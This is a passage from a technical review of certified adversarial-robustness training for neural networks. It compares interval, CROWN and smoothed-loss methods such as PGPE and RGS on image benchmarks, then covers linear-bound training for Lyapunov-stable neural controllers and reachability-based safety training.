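| CC-Dist | 81.55% | 64.60% | 55.13% | 35.52% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| SortNet | 67.72% | 56.94% | 54.84% | 40.39% |

At 2/255, the newer methods have about nine points higher certified accuracy than plain interval training, and over ten points higher clean accuracy. At 8/255, all the interval-based methods are within 0.6 points of one another in certified accuracy, which is about as much as repeated runs vary. Over six runs, CC-Dist averaged 35.05% (95% confidence interval ±0.5 points), and CC-IBP without a teacher averaged 34.89%.

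SortNet, which has clearly the best results at 8/255, is not a ReLU network. Its architecture guarantees that no output can change by more than the largest change to any pixel, so it does not need a convex relaxation to bound the effect of a perturbation. De Palma, who developed CC-Dist, suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this radius.

Kaulen and colleagues warn against ranking methods by a single result each, because every method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. At 2/255, for example, AD-CERT has half a point more certified accuracy than CC-Dist but 2.3 points less clean accuracy, so neither is better on both measures. Kaulen and colleagues instead searched for each method's Pareto front, the set of results where neither accuracy can improve without the other falling.

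Kaulen and colleagues compared intervals, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP. At radius 2/255, only SABR and MTL-IBP contributed to the combined front. SABR generally had higher clean accuracy, while MTL-IBP reached slightly higher certified accuracy. At 8/255, all four methods contributed, and plain intervals and CROWN-IBP gave the best certified accuracy among networks with high clean accuracy. The differences were small throughout. They conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled.

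They also measured how the field's habit of tuning on test images affects results. When they tuned on held-out training images instead, every front on CIFAR-10 was worse. Published accuracies therefore overstate how well these networks would do on new images, and a lead of a few tenths of a point is little evidence that one method is better.

### Does looseness itself do the harm?

De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023), in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, attributed more of the harm to loose bounds. They compared certified training with adversarial training by accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. This measure doesn't penalize networks that are hard to certify. The certified methods were two versions of interval training, plus CROWN-IBP and CAP.

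Adversarial training usually produced more accurate networks than certified training. On CIFAR-10, even the best certified method was up to 25 points less accurate on clean images and up to 15 points less accurate under attack. On Tiny ImageNet, the gaps reached 35 and 20 points. MNIST with limits on each pixel was an exception, where training with the best relaxation produced more robust networks than adversarial training did.

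The ranking of the relaxations also supports their case. CAP, the tightest of the four, was best for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. When the limit applied to the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation instead of to each pixel, CAP was also best on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and intervals were worst. The paradox of certified training thus disappears for these perturbations, at least at the small radii they tested.

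To find the cause, De Bartolomeis and colleagues compared CAP with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and on synthetic data made of two concentric spheres with different labels. The gap between the two methods widened as the perturbation radius grew, and on the spheres it also widened as the classes moved closer together. The researchers trace both effects to unstable ReLUs, where relaxations are loosest.

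Other experiments support part of this view. When Jovanović and colleagues widened intervals without adding jumps, accuracy fell steadily, and SABR outperforms interval training at a radius of 2/255 by propagating a smaller box. But looseness can't explain why training with tighter bounds gives worse results at large radii. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, Lee and colleagues' CAP network was far less robust under attack than their interval network, although CAP's bounds are tighter on an ordinary network. The experiments on spheres and radii compare only CAP with adversarial training, so they cannot separate the looseness of CAP's bound from the difficulty of optimising it.

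Newer methods have narrowed the gap at small radii by giving the loose bound less influence. At 2/255, the AD-CERT student classifies 68.39% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under AutoAttack, four points less than its adversarially trained teacher. On clean images, it is 9.5 points behind. At 8/255, it trails the teacher by 5.3 points under attack and almost 20 points on clean images.

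## Smoothing the loss to train with tight bounds, 2024–2026

The leading methods for image classifiers gave interval bounds less influence but still computed them. Balauca and colleagues instead kept the tight bounds and changed the optimisation, an approach Jovanović had considered more promising than repairing the relaxations. Their technique, Gaussian loss smoothing, replaces the loss at the current weights with its average over random weights nearby. If roughness, jumps and sensitivity make tight bounds train badly, removing them by averaging should let tight bounds train better networks than looser bounds do.

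### Averaging over nearby weights

Let L(θ) be the certified loss of a network with weights θ. The smoothed loss is

L_σ(θ) = E[L(θ + ξ)],

where ξ is a vector of independent, normally distributed numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and E denotes the average over all such vectors. The noise affects the weights only during training. The finished network is an ordinary one, and a verifier certifies it in the usual way.

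Balauca and colleagues state three properties in a theorem:

- L_σ is continuous and has derivatives of every order, even where L jumps. The only condition is that L grows no faster than exp(|θ|^(2−δ)), for some δ between 0 and 2.
- If the weights stay in a bounded region, L_σ is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that it changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance the weights move.
- Smoothing reduces the sharpness of a local minimum. Sharpness here is the largest difference between the loss at the minimum and the loss elsewhere in the widest surrounding region that has no other local minimum.

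The first property holds because moving θ only shifts the bell curve that weights the average, and the bell curve is smooth even if L is not. For a single weight, the derivative is

L_σ′(θ) = E[ξ·L(θ + ξ)]/σ².

This formula contains values of L but not its derivatives. It also implies that if |L| never exceeds B, the slope of L_σ is at most about 0.8B/σ, a bound that becomes very large when σ is very small. The smoothed loss is therefore continuous for every σ, but it changes gradually over a training step only if σ is large enough.

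The proof of the claim about sharpness is weaker. It omits the loss outside the region around the minimum, which is reasonable only if σ is small compared with the region. Stronger smoothing can, for example, remove a shallow dip on the side of a wide bowl, leaving only the deeper minimum at the bottom. This helps training, but not by reducing sharpness. The theorem also does not guarantee that the best minimum survives, since smoothing can remove a deep minimum if it is narrow enough.

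### Smoothing a jump

The network ReLU(x + w) + 1, with x between −1 and 1, shows the effect of σ. CROWN's lower bound on its output is 1 when w ≤ 0 and w when w > 0, so the bound jumps at w = 0. Ordinary gradient descent that minimises this bound from w = 0.25 with a learning rate of 0.1 crosses the jump on its third step.

Averaging the bound over normal noise gives

L_σ(w) = 1 + (w − 1)·Φ(w/σ) + σ·φ(w/σ),

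where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number is below t. The derivative is

Φ(w/σ) − φ(w/σ)/σ.

The first term is the average slope of the bound at nearby weights. The second comes from the jump and pushes w up when w is close to 0. With σ = 0.1, the first step takes w from 0.25 to about 0.17. The two terms cancel there, and training settles without reaching the jump.

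| σ | Minimum of the smoothed loss | CROWN's bound at that w |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | w = 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | w = 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | w = 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 1 | w = −0.30 | 1 |

With σ = 0.01, the smoothed loss has its minimum at a good weight, but training misses it. The jump affects the slope only within a few hundredths of w = 0, so the third step still lands at w = −0.05, where the smoothed loss is almost 1. The slope at w = 0 is about −39, so a step from there would move w by almost 4. With σ = 1, the average includes so many weights on the other side of the jump that the minimum moves there. Training then moves to w = −0.30, where CROWN's actual bound is 1.

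Balauca and colleagues found the same pattern when they added smoothing to their plot of the CROWN loss of a small convolutional network. A σ of 0.000001 kept the local minimum near the starting weights, 0.00005 removed it, and 0.0005 made the loss almost flat. But training worked best with values between 0.001 and 0.01, above the level that nearly flattened the plot. The plot is a poor guide to choosing σ because it follows only one direction from one set of weights.

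### PGPE: estimating the gradient from loss values

A network has too many weights to compute the average exactly. One of the two algorithms that Balauca and colleagues use to estimate its gradient is PGPE (policy gradients with parameter-based exploration), which Sehnke and colleagues published in 2010. At each training step, PGPE

1. draws k random vectors ξ₁, …, ξₖ,
2. computes the certified loss at θ + ξᵢ and at θ − ξᵢ for each of them,
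3. averages ξᵢ·(L(θ + ξᵢ) − L(θ − ξᵢ))/(2σ²) over the k vectors, which gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of L_σ,
4. moves θ against this estimate.

It also adjusts σ, widening it when larger perturbations give lower losses than average and narrowing it when they give higher ones.

Near a jump, this estimate can point the opposite way from the ordinary gradient. In the example above, the ordinary gradient at w = 0.02 is 1, so gradient descent lowers w and crosses the jump. If PGPE draws ξ = 0.05, it compares a loss of 0.07 at w = 0.07 with a loss of 1 at w = −0.03. The difference is −0.93, so the step raises w.

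The main weakness is that the estimate covers few directions. It is a combination of the k random vectors and contains no information about any other direction. Balauca and colleagues computed 256 losses per step, which gives 128 directions in a space of more than 5,000 weights. In a test on MNIST, raising the number of losses from 64 to 1,024 increased certified accuracy from 94.07% to 94.50% and computation from 88 to 1,192 GPU-hours. Training started from a PGD-trained network that already had a certified accuracy of 94.02%.

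### Training on α-CROWN

PGPE needs only loss values, so it can train on bounds that have no useful derivative. Balauca and colleagues tried α-CROWN, which starts from CROWN and searches for better slopes for the lower bounds of unstable ReLUs. To save time, they started every slope at ½ and took a single step of length ½, so each slope ended at 0 or 1. This takes twice as much computation as CROWN.

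They used a network with only 1,100 weights, on MNIST at ε = 0.1:

| Bound | Optimisation | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Ordinary gradients | 89.76% | 82.46% |
| CROWN | Ordinary gradients | 89.24% | 68.47% |
| CROWN | PGPE | 91.94% | 85.00% |
| α-CROWN | PGPE | 92.15% | 85.15% |

PGPE raised the certified accuracy of CROWN training by 16.5 points, which put it above interval training. Using α-CROWN added another 0.15 points, or 15 of the 10,000 test images, which is too small a gain to show that the tighter bound helped.

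This version of α-CROWN is also close to the one-step method of Lee and colleagues, who trained with ordinary gradients, so it may not need PGPE. Bounds from branch-and-bound or multi-neuron relaxations would be stronger candidates for PGPE. Balauca and colleagues suggest using such bounds for the very small networks in aircraft control or medical devices.

### PGPE on a small convolutional network

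The main comparison used CNN3, a network with two convolutional layers and about 5,200 weights on MNIST or 6,800 on CIFAR-10. Balauca and colleagues certified every network with the same complete verifier, MN-BaB. The table gives certified accuracy.

| Dataset | ε | Bound | Ordinary gradients | PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | Intervals | 91.23% | 87.02% |
| MNIST | 0.1 | hBox | 88.18% | 90.57% |
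| MNIST | 0.1 | CROWN-IBP | 88.76% | 90.23% |
| MNIST | 0.1 | CROWN | 90.04% | 91.53% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | Intervals | 77.23% | 74.00% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | hBox | 57.86% | 70.52% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | CROWN-IBP | 70.55% | 71.95% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | CROWN | 66.69% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Intervals | 37.69% | 34.09% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 35.75% | 37.51% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | CROWN | 36.72% | 38.95% |
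| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Intervals | 25.72% | 21.75% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 22.66% | 21.40% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | CROWN | 22.97% | 22.19% |

In their earlier comparison, Jovanović and colleagues certified each network with the bound used to train it, so weak certificates could have caused some of the deficit of tight bounds. In the newer results, accuracy under attack exceeds certified accuracy by less than 0.1 points for every network trained with ordinary gradients. The network trained on hBox at ε = 0.3 is therefore actually less robust than the one trained on intervals, by 19 points.

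Under PGPE, CROWN does better than intervals at every radius. Its lead is between four and five points at the small radii, but only 0.3 and 0.4 points at the large ones, with one run per setting. Ordinary interval training has the best result at both large radii, with 77.23% against 74.28% on MNIST and 25.72% against 22.19% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, CROWN's certified accuracy was slightly lower with PGPE than with ordinary gradients.

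The reversal in the ranking is weaker evidence for smoothing than it looks, because PGPE also made interval training worse, by three to four points in every setting. The interval loss was already smooth, so the decline probably comes from other differences between the runs. Each PGPE run started from a network trained against PGD, whereas the ordinary runs started from random weights scaled to suit interval bounds. The number of epochs and the learning rate also differed. A PGD-trained network has extremely loose interval bounds, and its weights must change a lot before those bounds become useful. PGPE changes the weights slowly because it explores so few directions. This may hurt interval training more than CROWN training, which starts with much tighter bounds.

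### RGS: averaging gradients

The other algorithm, randomised gradient smoothing (RGS), computes the ordinary gradient at several random perturbations of the weights and averages the results. Each gradient covers all the weights, so a few samples are enough. Balauca and colleagues used two per step, which doubles the computation of ordinary training. After timing a single epoch of PGPE on the five-layer network described below, they estimated that RGS was 40 times faster on MNIST and about 22 times faster on CIFAR-10.

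The average gradient normally equals the gradient of the smoothed loss if the loss is continuous, but not if the loss has a jump, because the gradients on either side don't include the jump. In the example with ReLU(x + w) + 1, which Balauca and colleagues use to motivate smoothing, the average is only Φ(w/σ), without the second term that pushes w away from 0. This average is positive everywhere, so RGS keeps lowering w until it crosses the jump, and therefore fails on this example for every value of σ.

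They acknowledge the limitation but argue that it may not matter much. If a loss is the sum of a continuous part and a piecewise constant part, RGS minimises the continuous part, whose minimum may be close to that of the full loss. In the example, however, the continuous part is max(w, 0), which is smallest at w ≤ 0, where the bound is at its worst. With several weights, RGS may not minimise any function. For the loss a·sign(b), with weights a and b, the averaged gradients are not the gradient of any function, so where RGS ends up depends on the path it takes.

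RGS nevertheless gives cleaner evidence than PGPE, because its runs used the same starting weights, schedule and settings as the ordinary ones. On CNN3, with MNIST at ε = 0.1, certified accuracy changed as follows:

| Bound | Ordinary gradients | RGS |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 91.23% | 90.46% |
| CROWN-IBP | 88.76% | 90.71% |
| CROWN | 90.04% | 91.88% |

The noise helped both of the tighter bounds by almost two points but slightly hurt intervals, so it does not act as a useful regulariser for every certified loss. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, RGS raised CROWN from 36.72% to 41.14%, more than PGPE did. PGPE was clearly better only on the network with 1,100 weights, with 85.00% against 82.66% for RGS. Balauca and colleagues attribute this to the network's size, because PGPE can explore a smaller number of weights more fully.

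RGS's gradients do not account for the jumps in the loss, so these gains must come from something else. Averaging may even out the many kinks and bends in the loss, or the noise may keep training away from narrow minima. Either effect would fit the explanations based on smoothness and sensitivity better than the one based on continuity.

### How much smoothing adds on a larger network

RGS made it possible to train CNN5, which has three convolutional and two fully connected layers, with 166,000 weights on MNIST and 281,000 on CIFAR-10. Balauca and colleagues compared RGS with interval training and with methods that combine interval bounds and attacks, after tuning the combined methods for this network.

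| Method | Clean, MNIST 0.1 | Certified, MNIST 0.1 | Clean, CIFAR-10 2/255 | Certified, CIFAR-10 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 97.94% | 95.82% | 54.92% | 45.36% |
| SABR | 98.81% | 96.28% | 66.73% | 52.11% |
| MTL-IBP | 98.74% | 96.25% | 67.03% | 53.81% |
| CROWN, ordinary gradients | 98.50% | 95.95% | 65.43% | 53.16% |
| CROWN, RGS | 98.97% | 97.15% | 67.88% | 54.91% |

On CIFAR-10, CROWN with RGS certified 9.6 points more than interval training. Switching to CROWN with ordinary gradients accounted for 7.8 of those points, and smoothing added the other 1.8. Lee and colleagues had already found that tight bounds beat intervals at this radius, so most of the gain is the known advantage of tight bounds at small radii. On MNIST, most of the gain came from smoothing, which added 1.2 points, while the switch added 0.1.

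Smoothing matters more in the comparison with MTL-IBP, which adds a small share of the interval loss to an adversarial loss. On CIFAR-10, CROWN trails MTL-IBP by 0.7 points without smoothing and leads it by 1.1 points with smoothing. A lead of this size from a single run could be partly chance, but CROWN with RGS also came first on MNIST and on Tiny ImageNet, where it certified 19.73% at 1/255, compared with 18.07% for MTL-IBP and 13.92% for intervals.

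The lead grew when Balauca and colleagues widened CNN5 to 1.25 million weights. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the wider network reached 59.34% with CROWN and RGS and 56.36% with MTL-IBP. They did not report results for ordinary CROWN training on this network, so we don't know how much smoothing contributed there.

Depth also seems to affect which bound is better. With ordinary gradients on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN is one point behind intervals on CNN3 and almost eight points ahead on CNN5. Interval errors can grow exponentially with depth, so Balauca and colleagues expect tightness to matter more in deeper networks. But CNN5 is also much wider than CNN3, so the comparison does not isolate depth.

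### Large radii

Smoothing did not remove the paradox at large radii. The table shows CNN5 on MNIST at ε = 0.3 and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. In the last row, RGS starts from the weights of the interval-trained network.

| Method | Certified, MNIST | Under attack, MNIST | Certified, CIFAR-10 | Under attack, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 87.71% | 87.80% | 29.12% | 29.14% |
| MTL-IBP | 88.68% | 88.95% | 29.62% | 29.73% |
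| CROWN, RGS | 87.04% | 87.17% | 25.25% | 25.93% |
| CROWN, RGS, from interval weights | 88.69% | 88.79% | 29.25% | 29.31% |

Balauca and colleagues suggest that networks need stronger regularisation at large radii to remain certifiable, and that CROWN provides too little. They speculate that a large radius creates many more unstable ReLUs, which would make verification exponentially harder. Their CIFAR-10 measurements fit this explanation badly. The CROWN network withstood the attack on 25.93% of images, and the verifier certified nearly all of those, so the network is not hard to certify. It is less robust than the interval network, which has a certified accuracy of 29.12%.

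Starting tight-bound training from the interval-trained weights closed the gap. This order reverses the CROWN-IBP schedule, which starts on the tighter bound and finishes on intervals. Certified accuracy rose over the starting network by 1.0 point on MNIST and 0.1 points on CIFAR-10. Training with the tight bound can therefore at least keep a good solution that it did not reach on its own. The gains may partly come from longer training, because there was no control run that continued interval training for the same number of extra epochs.

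### The cost of training with CROWN

CROWN needs a separate backward pass from every hidden layer, and smoothing multiplies that computation. On a single Nvidia L4 graphics card, training CNN5 on CIFAR-10 took one hour with intervals and just over three hours with MTL-IBP. RGS with CROWN used about 2.2 GPU-hours per epoch on the same type of card, or about 350 for the full 160 epochs, roughly 110 times as much as MTL-IBP. Some PGPE runs on the far smaller CNN3 took more than a week on eight cards.

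This limits the size of the networks. The standard architecture for certified training, CNN7, has 17.2 million weights on CIFAR-10, and Balauca and colleagues did not have the computing resources to train it with CROWN. They list a certified accuracy of 63.24% at 2/255 for CNN7 trained with MTL-IBP, slightly below the 64.41% that Melis and colleagues report for the same method. Even the lower figure is almost four points above the best CROWN network. Smoothed CROWN training is better than MTL-IBP when both use the same architecture and the radius is small, but someone with a fixed computing budget would probably still do better by training a larger network with MTL-IBP.

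CROWN with RGS compares more favourably with plain interval training. The widened CNN5 trained this way reached 59.34%, against 55.99% for CNN7 trained on intervals, with only about a fourteenth as many weights. This agrees with Mao and colleagues' finding that interval training needs width to compensate for its restrictions.

Smoothing had not displaced intervals by 2026, and *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* attributes their continued use to how well they optimise.

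### Linear bounds for neural controllers

Training with tight bounds is more practical in control engineering, where networks are tiny and have few inputs. A neural controller reads the state of a system, such as the position and speed of a drone, and chooses an action. Engineers usually prove that it returns the system to a target state by finding a Lyapunov function V, which, like an energy, is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If every step from within some region around the target lowers V and stays in the region, the system will reach the target from anywhere in the region.

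The proof must cover the entire region, which is much larger than the perturbation set around one image. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, divide the region into boxes and train the controller and V together. For each box, they use CROWN-IBP to compute an upper bound on how far any state in it violates the Lyapunov condition, and the loss penalises bounds above zero. After each epoch, they halve every box that still has a positive bound, along whichever dimension lowers the loss most.

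Linear bounds suit this problem because the condition compares V before and after a step, and both values depend on the same state. Suppose V(x) = |x| and each step multiplies x by 0.9. For x between 1 and 1.2, V changes by −0.1x, so it falls by at least 0.1. Interval arithmetic bounds the two values separately, with the new value at most 1.08 and the old value at least 1, so it cannot rule out an increase of 0.08. A linear bound keeps the dependence on x and gives the exact maximum change, −0.1.

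Splitting also makes the boxes small, so each probably leaves few ReLUs unstable. This may be why Shi and colleagues needed no smoothing. Jovanović and colleagues give the same reason for why tight bounds have trained well on image classifiers at small radii.

They compared their method with counterexample-guided training, which searches for individual states that violate the condition and trains on them. The last column gives the volume of the certified region relative to that of the counterexample method.

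| System | Training, counterexamples | Training, bounds | Verification, counterexamples | Verification, bounds | Relative region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 8.4 min | 1.7 min | 33 s | 1.8 s | 2.1 |
| Quadrotor, full state | 8.1 min | 1.5 h | 1.1 h | 49 s | 16.5 |
| Quadrotor, sensor readings only | 7.5 min | 2.0 h | 8.9 h | 0.8 h | 164 |

The verifier reused the boxes from training. Without them, it took 144 seconds to verify the full-state quadrotor and did not finish verifying the other quadrotor within 12 hours. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) recommends the same kind of training but reports only a fivefold speed-up in verification for a quadrotor.

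The results show that linear bounds can work as a training loss without being replaced by interval bounds at the end of training. They do not show that interval bounds would have done worse, because the comparison was with a method that trains on counterexamples. The two methods also use different loss terms to enlarge the region, which may explain part of the difference in the last column. The controllers have only eight neurons per hidden layer, and the systems have at most eight input dimensions. Splitting is much less practical for images, which have hundreds or thousands of input dimensions.

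Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers*, also train on linear bounds, for object-pushing robots and quadrotors. Their loss penalises the size of the set of states the system might reach under bounded disturbances. They use CROWN for the neural networks and Taylor models for the physical equations. A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval that contains the remaining error. To keep training stable, they gradually lengthen the time horizon and increase the disturbance, much like the ramp-up of ε in image classification.

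If the network is small enough, one can even compute the reachable set exactly. Chung and Kousik (2025), in *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis*, represent it with hybrid zonotopes in the control-engineering sense, which use two-valued variables to record whether each ReLU is on. They train the network to keep its outputs out of an unsafe set. They measure safety by r, the smallest scaling of the input set at which some output touches the unsafe set. If r = 0.6, even an input set shrunk to 60% of its size is unsafe. The network is safe once r exceeds 1, so they use 1 − r as the loss.

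Computing r exactly requires a mixed-integer program, whose solution may not change when the weights change slightly, so the gradient can be zero or undefined. Chung and Kousik therefore let the two-valued variables take any value in between and differentiate the resulting linear program, so the training signal comes from a convex relaxation. They use the exact program only to check, every five steps, whether the network is safe.

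Training a network with two inputs and 240 neurons took 48 seconds, nearly all of it spent on the gradient of the linear program. In another experiment, a controller with just three hidden neurons needed 625 steps to become safe. Training failed to converge with too high a learning rate or with plain gradient descent instead of Adam.
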